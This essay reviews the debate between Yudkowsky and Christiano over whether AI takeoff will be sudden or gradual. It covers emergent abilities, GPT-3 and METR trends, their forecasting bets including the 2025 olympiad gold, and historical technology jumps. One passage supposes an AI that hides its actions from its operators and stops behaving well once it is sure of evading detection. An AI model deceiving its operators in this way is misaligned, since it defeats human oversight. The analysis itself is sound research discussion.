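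Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on models of the GPT-3 family. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. Using more test problems, they also found small but real success rates in models that had seemed to have none. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported cases of emergence came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

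If each three-digit addition in the table took five independent steps, the same calculation run backwards would give the five larger models success rates per step of about 35%, 38%, 39%, 61% and 96%. The final rise, from 8% to 80% of sums, then looks much less dramatic, because it becomes a rise from 61% to 96% per step over nearly four doublings in size. But the rise from 39% to 61% came in a single doubling, after two increases of more than a doubling each had added only about four points in total.

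Compounding therefore seems to explain much of the jump in arithmetic, but not all of it. The calculation is rough, since nobody knows how many steps GPT-3 used, and a score of 0.9% means only 18 correct answers out of 2,000. Wei and colleagues had considered all-or-nothing scoring as an explanation but thought it incomplete, because sudden gains also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where an answer does not have several parts that must all be right.

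Later research supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This happened even with smoother ways of scoring. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so loss helped predict scores, but only for someone who already knew the threshold.

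In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the improvement appear at a smaller size. They could then sometimes predict the threshold at which a model without that training would acquire the ability, up to about four times the compute ahead. The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was much larger, at about 160 times the compute.

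Rosie Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that whether a model acquires an ability also depends partly on chance. They trained small models repeatedly from different random starting numbers, and near the threshold some runs acquired an ability while others of the same size did not. Larger models succeeded more often, and the probability of success could rise gradually with size. Laboratories usually train their largest model only once, so they see a single success or failure.

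For takeoff, whether anyone is watching a smooth measure beforehand matters more than whether one exists. An all-or-nothing score is often the right one for practical purposes, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong and a break-in that fails at the last step has still failed. Partial scores can still give warning if someone knows which steps the task requires and tests weaker models on them.

Large gaps between releases give people less warning of new abilities. One participant in the 2021 debate noted that every sudden jump looks gradual if examined closely enough, but laboratories scale their models in large steps. A single step can take a model halfway up the curve for an ability, as roughly happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic. OpenAI also trained intermediate sizes, but outsiders first learned about them from the same paper that announced the largest model. The participant worried that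 a dangerous ability could arrive in the same way, without a weaker version to alert anyone.

### From no revenue to some

In an earlier forum discussion, one participant argued against judging GPT-3 by a single measure, because a discontinuity in any important respect could matter. A model's perplexity could stay on trend while its reasoning, common sense or coding ability jumped, and a jump in any of these might be enough to change who holds power. The participant did not think GPT-3 was such a jump, because it seemed to continue the trend of earlier GPT models.

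The start of paid text generation was a more concrete example. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 by the token. If GPT-3 was the first language model to succeed commercially this way, a graph of revenue from such models would stay at zero for years and then start rising soon after its release. A participant who raised the example assumed that a model with GPT-2's perplexity could not have been sold like this. On that assumption, the perplexity trend would have helped predict revenue only if someone had known beforehand how low perplexity had to go.

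Forecasting is easier in Go. A forecaster could extend the trend in programs' ratings to the level of human professionals and estimate when programs would start to beat them. For text, people had the trend in prediction error but did not know what error corresponded to a given test score.

Barnett answered that every product goes from zero revenue to some revenue with its first sale, so a first sale does not distinguish AI from the many products that then develop gradually. He expected GPT-3's revenue to grow fairly continuously once it began. AI Impacts excludes first steps from zero for much the same reason. The objector largely agreed about revenue growth after the first sale, at least until something like a new competitor changed the trend.

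They still disagreed about what graphs of trends are useful for. The objector compared GPT-3 with the economic value of horses, which changed smoothly for most of history. The informative moments were the domestication of horses, the invention of stirrups and the arrival of the car, when one trend ended and another began. Someone who extrapolates a trend will be right in most years but will miss these moments, which matter most. The objector expected a similar break at some point between 2020 and 2050, when AI would become able to find serious security flaws in software after smooth progress on simpler problems.

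The revenue example is weak evidence of a jump, because revenue rises from zero with the first sale however gradually the technology improved. It is better evidence that a threshold can be hard to locate. If the first application beyond the threshold is small, as OpenAI's early sales were, people have time to learn from it. The example doesn't show whether a dangerous ability would also start small.

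### The change that people felt

Yudkowsky asked Christiano how one would measure progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such measure would capture the qualitative change that many people said they felt. Christiano suggested discussing a particular application. He also pointed to the extra spending and said that GPT-3 was "still really dumb".

Yudkowsky also thought GPT-3 had little economic value, but for a different reason. He compared it with a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which is almost worthless on ordinary roads because passengers cannot rely on it. Handling the last 1% would make it far more valuable. Christiano thought GPT-3's general lack of intelligence was a much bigger obstacle than the few cases it did not cover. His view implies that the value of language models should have risen steadily as they became smarter, whereas Yudkowsky's implies that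 it should have stayed low and then risen sharply once they became reliable enough.

In the later online debate, Yudkowsky said that he cared about milestones, such as when GPT-3 became useful through well-written prompts alone. He admitted that these are hard to define even in hindsight. Christiano was willing to predict revenue, the jobs AI would do or scores on existing benchmarks, and invited anyone who thought these were the wrong measures to propose another. Unless someone did, he was sceptical that there was a jump to explain.

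Yudkowsky's milestones may be closer to what matters, but as Barnett remarked, it is suspicious if the sudden changes are always the ones that nobody can measure. Christiano's measures can be checked, but they may miss an ability that nobody thought to test. Arithmetic avoids both problems, since it is easy to measure and did improve abruptly as models got larger.

### GPT-3 on METR's trend

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, later devised a measure that covers both GPT-2 and GPT-3. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues described it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and used those times to estimate the length of task that each model completes half the time. They call this the model's *time horizon*. It was about two seconds for GPT-2 and about nine for GPT-3. From 2019 to early 2025,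 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

At that rate, the horizon should have grown a little over fourfold in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, from two seconds to about nine, so GPT-3 was almost exactly on trend. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a doubling time of about 196 days, or roughly six and a half months, over the full series. This raises the expected horizon for GPT-3 to about ten seconds, which puts GPT-3 a month or two behind the trend.

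This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because METR fitted the trend after the fact, mostly to later models, and included GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the fit. GPT-2 is also the only earlier model in the series, so in May 2020 there was no trend on this measure to compare GPT-3 with. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points to judge whether a new one is a jump.

The two early values are also less certain than the later ones. They rest mainly on tasks that take a person a few seconds, such as choosing the right file from a list. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3, so METR used a later replacement, davinci-002. If either model's true horizon were twice or half the estimate, GPT-3 would move about seven months ahead of or behind the trend.

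An error of that size could easily hide or create a lead like the one or two years Barnett saw on the Penn Treebank, especially if both estimates were wrong in opposite directions. It would not be enough to make GPT-3 look like a ten-year jump. The early points are also little help in judging whether the pace is constant. In METR's revised figures, the doubling time since 2024 is only 89 days, less than half the average for the whole series, and two models from 2019 and 2020 cannot show when the faster pace began.

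## Forecasts and bets made in advance

METR drew its trend line years after GPT-3 appeared, and both sides also made many of their claims about AlphaGo and GPT-3 after seeing the results. Earlier forecasts are better evidence of what each view implied, because nobody could adjust them to fit the results. Few exist, and most came from people who had no part in the takeoff dispute.

### Who expected AlphaGo

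In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told Wired that programs might need about ten more years to beat the best Go players. People at DeepMind and elsewhere later said that experts had expected to wait a decade or more, which made AlphaGo look very early.

Other specialists had been more optimistic. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Game-AI specialists at a meeting around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Nobody had surveyed the experts properly, so how surprising AlphaGo looks depends on which experts a writer quotes.

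Yamashita's trend forecast missed by only a year, but he was lucky in when he made it. Programs' ranks soon stalled for about three years, and the same method applied in 2014 would have given a later date. DeepMind later rated the best humans about 1,750 points above Crazy Stone. At the old rate of 200 to 230 points a year, programs that had reached Crazy Stone's level in 2012 would have caught up with the best humans around 2020. By that estimate, AlphaGo was about four years early, and Coulom was only slightly too pessimistic about the trend he could see.

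Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts of future events, had a question on whether a program would beat a top human Go player in 2016. The median forecast was around 30% before the news of Fan Hui's defeat and 90% after it. Forecasters gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of beating Lee Sedol. This was presumably lower than 90% because a program that lost in March could still beat a top player later in the year. The early 30% is less impressive because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened.

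Yudkowsky admitted in his 2017 post for MIRI that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo's speed. A result that goes further in a theory's direction than the theorist expected may well support the theory, but it earns the theorist no credit as a forecaster. In September 2021, Christiano expected progress in Go to look "completely fine" when plotted against time or research spending, but said he did not know in much detail what had happened and should not get much credit for explaining it afterwards.

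### Who expected GPT-3

Metaculus forecasts from before GPT-3 had mixed accuracy. Forecasters overestimated how much the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank would improve in 2019, though the main problem was apparently the question's wording. In early 2020, they correctly expected a great increase in the number of parameters in the largest models. Neither question was about learning a task from a few examples, the ability that most impressed people, so even accurate forecasts on both would not show that anyone had foreseen what GPT-3 could do.

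In the comments on his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave Dario Amodei some credit "because he clearly called it in advance". He told Christiano that being unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect was not enough, and that forecasters should make their predictions beforehand, ideally in public. By that standard, Yudkowsky could not claim credit for predicting GPT-3 himself.

### The argument over track records

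Yudkowsky started this quarrel by saying that AlphaGo and GPT-3 caught Hanson's admirers by surprise. He said the same of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and he thought readers convinced by Christiano's 2018 essay were the same sort of people. Forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to agree with Christiano about AI progress, had since early 2019 put the chance of a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes by 2031 at over 80%. They probably expected the breakthrough but were surprised that so much progress came so soon.

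Christiano thought the remark was condescending and wrong. He wrote that AlphaGo was "very unsurprising" to him and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He recognised that neither of them could prove this without predictions on record, so he offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology.

Yudkowsky replied that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines, so their predictions would mostly agree until late. Christiano accepted that this was possible, but argued that Yudkowsky should then not claim five years later that the world had turned out as he had said.

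Yudkowsky and Christiano had also struggled to agree on a bet about Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, which was new in 2021. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He suggested that Christiano describe one path, and he would bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted a single threshold to bet over or under, because he thought big jumps in value would surprise him but failures would not.

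A forecaster who would be surprised by very little is hard to refute, but also deserves little credit when something dramatic happens. Christiano's solution was to also count the cases where nothing dramatic happened. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of eight unlikely events a 12% chance and Christiano gives each a 4% chance. If none of them happens, Christiano's forecasts did better by a factor of (0.96/0.88)^8, or about two. If exactly one happens, Yudkowsky's did better by a factor of about 1.6. A single event like AlphaGo can therefore outweigh seven that didn't happen, but the calculation has to include all eight.

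In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over EfficientZero, a new program that had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, looked to him like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" at the frontier of AI. Gwern guessed that the best earlier DeepMind program of this type, a version of MuZero, would have needed about four times as many frames. Christiano thought the field might already have improved fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next, so he did not find another fourfold gain mind-blowing.

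Christiano added that nobody could gain much by citing isolated events to which he would have given, say, a 10% chance. They would also have to show that they had given those events a higher chance without doing worse at predicting the unsurprising outcomes that make up the other 90%. When Yudkowsky asked what would seriously challenge his view, Christiano named big applications of AI that came from clever insights in uncrowded fields. For example, he would have been really surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

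Some readers doubted that remarks in a debate could amount to a track record. One of them, Jotto999, wanted forecasts with probabilities, scored by how much probability each person gave to what happened. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, answered that almost nobody in the field meets this standard, and complained that critics dropped it whenever they wanted to say that Yudkowsky's record was bad. He guessed that a hundred old benchmark forecasts from each leading figure would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on general AI to trust. He may be right about general AI, but scored forecasts would have tested the charge of being caught flat-footed, which was about particular past events.

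### The olympiad bet

The argument led to one proper bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems, each worth seven points.

Christiano first guessed that in five years programs would solve about 10% of the problems on the math olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and one type of inequality. Yudkowsky thought theorem proving might be missing a key idea, as Go had been. He said he would "not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines in 2023 and a win at the olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1%. When someone pointed out that Metaculus gave an 8% chance of a win by 2025, Yudkowsky gave roughly twice that.

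| Forecast, November 2021 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Christiano: gold medal in 2024 | about 1%, soon raised to 2% |
| Christiano: gold medal by the end of 2025 | under 4% |
| Metaculus: gold medal by 2025 | about 8% |
| Yudkowsky: gold medal by the end of 2025 | at least 16% |
| Christiano, after studying old papers: gold medal | 8% |
| Christiano, after studying old papers: solving the hardest problem | 4% |

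Christiano raised his figures after going through ten years of past papers and imagining how a very impressive automatic prover would do. He thought gold was possible in two of those years, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in four. The number of problems needed for gold varies, and some problems that are hard for people are easy for a machine that can grind through the algebra.

Yudkowsky also asked how much warning Christiano expected to get. He argued that people who say something will not happen for five or ten years are right in most years, because it can only arrive in one of them, and that they often keep saying it until about two years before it happens. Christiano answered that he had no fixed number of years in mind. He said theorem proving had attracted little investment, so there were probably many easy gains left and hardly any trend to extrapolate.

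Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms in February 2022. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could take gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. The stake was "epistemic credit", which Christiano measured in bits. A forecaster gains the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for whatever happens:

- if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log2(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit;
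- if none does, Christiano gains log2(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit.

Yudkowsky stood to gain more because both men thought he would probably lose.

Yudkowsky commented under the post that they had found this disagreement only after he listed several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years, and $10 trillion being spent on training one model. Christiano did not expect many such programmers, and he thought people would face the main dangers of AI before training reached that scale. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was close to ending.

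Many outsiders thought both men were too pessimistic about the olympiad. One reader of the post gave a 30% chance of gold, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. A play-money market on Manifold stood at 58% until a trader pushed it down to 40%. Yudkowsky was the more optimistic of the two men, but both thought a gold medal unlikely, and someone who followed the market would easily have beaten him.

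### Gold in July 2025

In July 2024 DeepMind announced that its systems had reached silver-medal standard, which did not count for the bet. Christiano had given bronze or silver a probability of perhaps 20% and had said in advance that neither would change his mind.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long comment on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, explaining how he would judge the result. An AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but only complete solutions would count. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought his first forecasts were very low because he had overestimated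 how hard the tasks were in a field he knew well.

The market stood at 45% at some point before the contest. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level score. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's claim that an experimental language model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists graded the proofs and gave them 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind announced its result the following Monday. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, scoring exactly the minimum for gold.

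The results met Christiano's published terms, so Yudkowsky won the bit at stake. They also met the looser condition Yudkowsky had stated in 2021, that the technical capability should exist by the end of 2025. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the Manifold market had resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano did better on two smaller points. In 2021 he said that if an AI won gold, it had only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he suspected that Yudkowsky would expect a jump straight past the human level. Both systems solved five problems but failed on the sixth, which normally counted as the hardest under Christiano's rules.

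### What the olympiad result is worth

One bit doubles the odds, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight and Christiano one-third. Christiano first recommended this in the post, but a reader objected that it was far too strong for a question neither man had thought much about, and would have changed the weights by around 5%. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a general rule and moved it to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking rather than their theories.

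He had also warned that the question had little to do with his main claims. Theorem proving had no trend to extrapolate, little past investment and little economic importance, so a surprise there would not show that progress jumps in crowded fields. It is a little odd, then, that he said a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, roughly doubling the odds in each case. He reasoned that a win would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on gradual scaling.

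OpenAI's result gives that reason some support, because a three-person team took up the problem only a few months before the contest, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* But Google DeepMind reached the same score at the same contest by a somewhat different approach, so neither company had a lead. This looks like fast progress in a crowded field, where Christiano expects the leaders to stay close together.

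The medal is an all-or-nothing measure. If both systems had solved one problem fewer, they would have missed gold and Christiano would have won the bet, even though AI would have been almost as good at mathematics. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* argued before the contest that the medal's colour would not be the informative part of the result. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* pointed out that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest, solved one of the 2025 problems when it could submit the best of four attempts, and earned significant partial credit on two others.

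One can place the result on a smooth curve. Alexander Wei, who announced it for OpenAI, ordered a series of mathematics tests by how long a problem takes the best humans, from about 0.1 minutes through 1 and 10 to about 100 for the olympiad. He had not drawn this curve beforehand, and his own 2021 forecast of AI's progress in mathematics was much too low. Steady progress can still badly surprise people if it is faster than they expected. The olympiad is therefore better evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace than that AI made a discontinuous jump. It is also a much weaker reason to expect powerful AI to arrive suddenly than to expect it somewhat sooner.

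### Coding assistants and Nvidia

Christiano made two other predictions in September 2021 that later events can roughly test. He expected the yearly value of Codex to climb quickly to a starting point below $10 million and then double every year, though he hedged the numbers with "maybe something like". If it started at $10 million in 2021, doubling would bring it to $320 million in 2026.

The market for coding assistants has almost certainly grown much larger than Christiano's figure. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, cited one source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Many programmers use Anthropic's Claude models, and if coding brought in even 1% of that revenue, Anthropic alone would be earning $650 million a year from it, about twice Christiano's figure. He could fairly reply that he was talking about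 Codex, not the whole industry.

Even if a forecast of the amount were clearly wrong, that would not settle whether progress was smooth. Income would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to go from $10 million to $650 million in five years, and about fourfold a year to reach $10 billion. Either could be a smooth exponential curve, though steeper than the one Christiano had in mind. Yudkowsky proposed that Christiano should win if Codex's income rose smoothly and that he himself should win if it looked "jumpier". He asked how they could quantify that, but they never did.

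Christiano later made a forecast about machine translation that anyone with yearly figures could check. He valued the business at around $100 million a year and predicted that most of its growth would come in years when it less than tripled. Yudkowsky's guesses were hard to score. He thought romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars had "freedom-of-the-road", and Christiano had to ask what that meant. Yudkowsky also said he would not be surprised to hear that the chatbots had already passed $1 billion in China.

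The other prediction was about Nvidia, the main maker of the graphics processors that AI runs on. Christiano believed Nvidia was selling them at about ten times their cost, and that competition would reduce this markup and make computing cheaper. He also expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies that stood to gain from AI. He had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%, but said this only made him like the bet more. When Yudkowsky asked over what period the markup would fall, Christiano gave no date and spoke of an "eventual" move away from graphics processors.

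That move had not hurt Nvidia's sales by 2026. Fortune (2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported that revenue had risen 106% in a year and that $89 billion of the quarter's total came from data centres. These figures do not refute the forecast as Christiano worded it, because it was about markup, and a company can sell far more chips while earning less on each. They do count against his underlying expectation that Nvidia's lead would not last. But Yudkowsky had made no prediction about Nvidia, so Christiano's miss does not favour either view of takeoff.

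## From three results to a claim about takeoff

People could agree that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of trend in Go and less than a year ahead in chess, and that OpenAI was a year or two ahead with GPT-3, and still disagree about takeoff. A conclusion about takeoff also requires showing that Go is representative of AI in general, and that AI's record so far is a good guide to the period when AI becomes far more capable than people. Neither is obvious, since Go was a neglected field and none of the three systems could do AI research.

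### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and particle accelerators. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events each put at least one trend more than a century ahead of where past progress would have put it, counting only cases where the earlier trend was clear. The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb.

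| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 20 |
| More than 10 years, robust | 16 |
| More than 100 years | 15 |
| More than 100 years, robust | 12 |

In the average trend, large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about one per thousand years but accounted for 14% of all the progress. The share of progress may be a better guide to takeoff than the yearly rate, because a takeoff would involve a great deal of progress in a short time.

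These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions, many from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora or responding to a cash offer. Its researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

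One forecaster tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably had not been thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, the forecaster judged that 12, or 24%, had made a big jump, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. This sample is fairer, but the result depends more on one person's judgment. For AI, the forecaster raised the chance of a large robust jump to about 30%, perhaps partly because GPT-3 might have been one. That figure may therefore not be independent of the dispute over GPT-3.

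Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the online discussion of the 2021 debate that 24% was too high a starting point for AI and that a figure as low as 5% might be reasonable. He noted that people had already worked on AI for 60 years, and he saw nothing ahead comparable to the new physics behind nuclear weapons. He also pointed out that predicting a jump near human level is much more specific than predicting a jump somewhere in a technology's history.

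Jumps were more common in measures of product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These had 4.6 jumps per trend on average, against 0.7 for all other measures. The Paris Gun of the First World War, for example, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record AI Impacts knew of was around one mile. But it carried a small payload and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Takeoff concerns AI's overall usefulness, which is more like the value of a weapon than the height its shells reach, so these results slightly favour Christiano.

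Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, a new superconductor in 1987 put the record superconducting temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. A jump in one ability may therefore be a reason to expect more fast progress in that ability, but it is a weaker reason to expect a jump in a different one.

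Only two of the survey's 38 trends, chess ratings and image recognition, concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The image recognition trend had only two years of earlier results, and Go was not included, so the survey cannot show whether AI is more prone to jumps than other technologies.

### The trends nobody mentions

People discuss AlphaGo and GPT-3 because these systems surprised them, and surprising results usually include a higher proportion of jumps than the field as a whole. But fame is not a reliable sign of a jump. AI Impacts found no jump in US syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, and Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin seems to have improved output less abruptly than two obscure gins before it.

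AI Impacts raised this problem in 2018 when it considered AlphaZero's ability to play several games. It said that if this was the only jump among recent advances on many fronts, it was "not clear that this raises the expectation of discontinuities in AI very much", and that the jump would give no reason to expect another in any particular place. The same reasoning applies to AlphaGo's strength at Go. AI Impacts added that it would take the popular belief in AI jumps more seriously if there were a jump on a measure people had already worked hard to improve, a condition that Go only partly meets.

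A made-up example shows how much the other trends matter. Suppose that any given trend has a 5% chance of a Go-sized jump over some period on a "jumpy" view of AI, and a 2.5% chance on a "smooth" view. Someone who looks only at Go will find the jump twice as likely on the jumpy view. But suppose they then check 40 independent trends, including Go, and find that only Go jumped. The expected number of jumps is two on the jumpy view and one on the smooth view, and the probability of exactly one is 27% and 37% respectively. The evidence as a whole therefore favours the smooth view.

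Nobody has checked 40 AI trends in this way, so it is hard to know whether AlphaGo was typical or the one exception that people remember.

### How far one result should move anyone

A jump is evidence for a view only to the extent that the view made it more likely than its rival did. To take another illustrative case, suppose the jumpy view gave a Go-sized jump a 40% chance and the smooth view gave it 20%. Someone who begins with odds of 1 to 3 in favour of the jumpy view should then calculate

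new odds = old odds × (0.40 / 0.20) = 1/3 × 2 = 2/3.

Odds of 2 to 3 correspond to a probability of 40%, up from 25%. That is a noticeable change, but it concerns how AI progress usually goes, and takeoff might go differently. Suppose this person thinks a discontinuous takeoff has a 50% chance if AI progress is jumpy and a 20% chance if it is smooth. The overall probability of a discontinuous takeoff then rises only from 27.5% to 32%.

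The effect is even smaller if the two views implied similar chances of the result. If those chances were 40% and 35%, the same person's probability of a discontinuous takeoff would rise by less than one percentage point. The case of Go may be closer to this. Christiano's theory allows jumps in neglected fields, and AlphaGo's speed surprised Yudkowsky too, so their views probably did not imply very different odds beforehand.

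In 2013, Yudkowsky had suggested a way to make such evidence more useful. The abstract in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* proposes that each side write down curves showing what return it expects from investment in intelligence. People could then check which curves are ruled out by past observations, including the history of chess programs. If both men had published such curves before 2015, anyone could have worked out how likely AlphaGo was under each view.

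### What a continuous takeoff requires

Christiano's argument depends on AI's usefulness growing in step with the effort people put into it. AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect this even when a technology has a sharp threshold. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, and current guns reached only 100 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Bullet speed might then jump, but the gun would also cost far more, so buyers would not suddenly get much more for their money.

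Nuclear weapons seem to fit this argument. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, a jump that AI Impacts estimates was worth roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons made an explosion of a given size cheaper.

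The argument works only if investors know roughly where the threshold is and that it is worth reaching. Grace notes that people seem not to have realized nuclear weapons were possible until building them was already worth a huge effort. With AI, nobody knows how much more capable a system must become before it can, say, replace a research team, so companies might reach such a threshold while aiming at something else, without spending anything close to what reaching it is worth.

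Christiano's argument also depends on slightly weaker systems having nearly the same effect as the strongest one. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has less than 10% of the impact. He asked where to find the company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the slightly earlier version of Bitcoin that handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are weak evidence against Christiano's argument, because one firm can win most of a market that grows gradually.

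His example of an AI that hides its actions is stronger. If such an AI can conceal 95% of what it does, it has good reason to behave well, since its operators would probably catch it misbehaving. An AI that is certain of concealing everything no longer has that reason, so a small improvement in skill could change its behaviour completely. AI Impacts' argument about investment does little to address this example, because no company is paying for AI that deceives its operators.

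Yudkowsky also expected regulation and habit to keep weaker AI out of most of the economy, so that it would have little visible effect before a much stronger system arrived. Cotra replied that there could be huge gains in lightly regulated work such as chip design, manufacturing and shipping, and that programmers were already starting to use Codex. Sales of coding assistants since then support her on this point.

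### Thresholds

Gradual changes can produce a sudden result. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every few years after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 a converted bomber made the crossing at around four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts puts that crossing about 350 years ahead of the trend. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead.

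A similar jump came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew, and Grace thinks an observer could have predicted it. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Anyone who extended the trend in rocket speed could have estimated when military payloads would suddenly start crossing the Atlantic much faster. The jump could not have been predicted from the record of Atlantic crossings alone, because rockets did not appear in it until they could cross the whole ocean.

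Yudkowsky's main example is the nuclear pile. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, describes how Enrico Fermi's team brought the first one to its critical point in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on a multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. If one new neutron enters the pile in each round, the number in the pile settles at

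1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

This gives 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When *k* reaches 1, the number keeps growing. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in small steps, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. After the last step, the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes, although *k* was only 1.0006.

Smooth progress is therefore no argument against a threshold ahead. The radiation from Fermi's pile levelled off at every reading that afternoon except the last. But Fermi could predict the change. He had calculated that the pile would pass the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, and the formula shows the radiation rising ever more steeply as *k* approaches 1. Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that he had no comparable model for AI, and one wrote that the story showed only that such a change was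 plausible.

Yudkowsky has another threshold in mind besides self-improvement. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates self-improvement from the idea that general intelligence itself has a critical point, at which adding the last component makes a machine far more powerful. The evidence for such a point comes mainly from the contrast between humans and chimpanzees.

Christiano and AI Impacts answer that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build power stations, so human achievements could rise sharply even if the qualities it did select for improved steadily. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at usefulness. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution and engineering differ, but he thinks the human case still shows that a modest change in a brain's design can add ability in many fields at once. Human evolution is only one example, so it is hard to say how likely the same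 thing is in AI.

In 2021 Christiano suggested measuring the disagreement about self-improvement by how long a given AI would take to improve itself enormously without human help. He guessed that this time was halving about once a year. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would finish long before the faster one arrived. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier.

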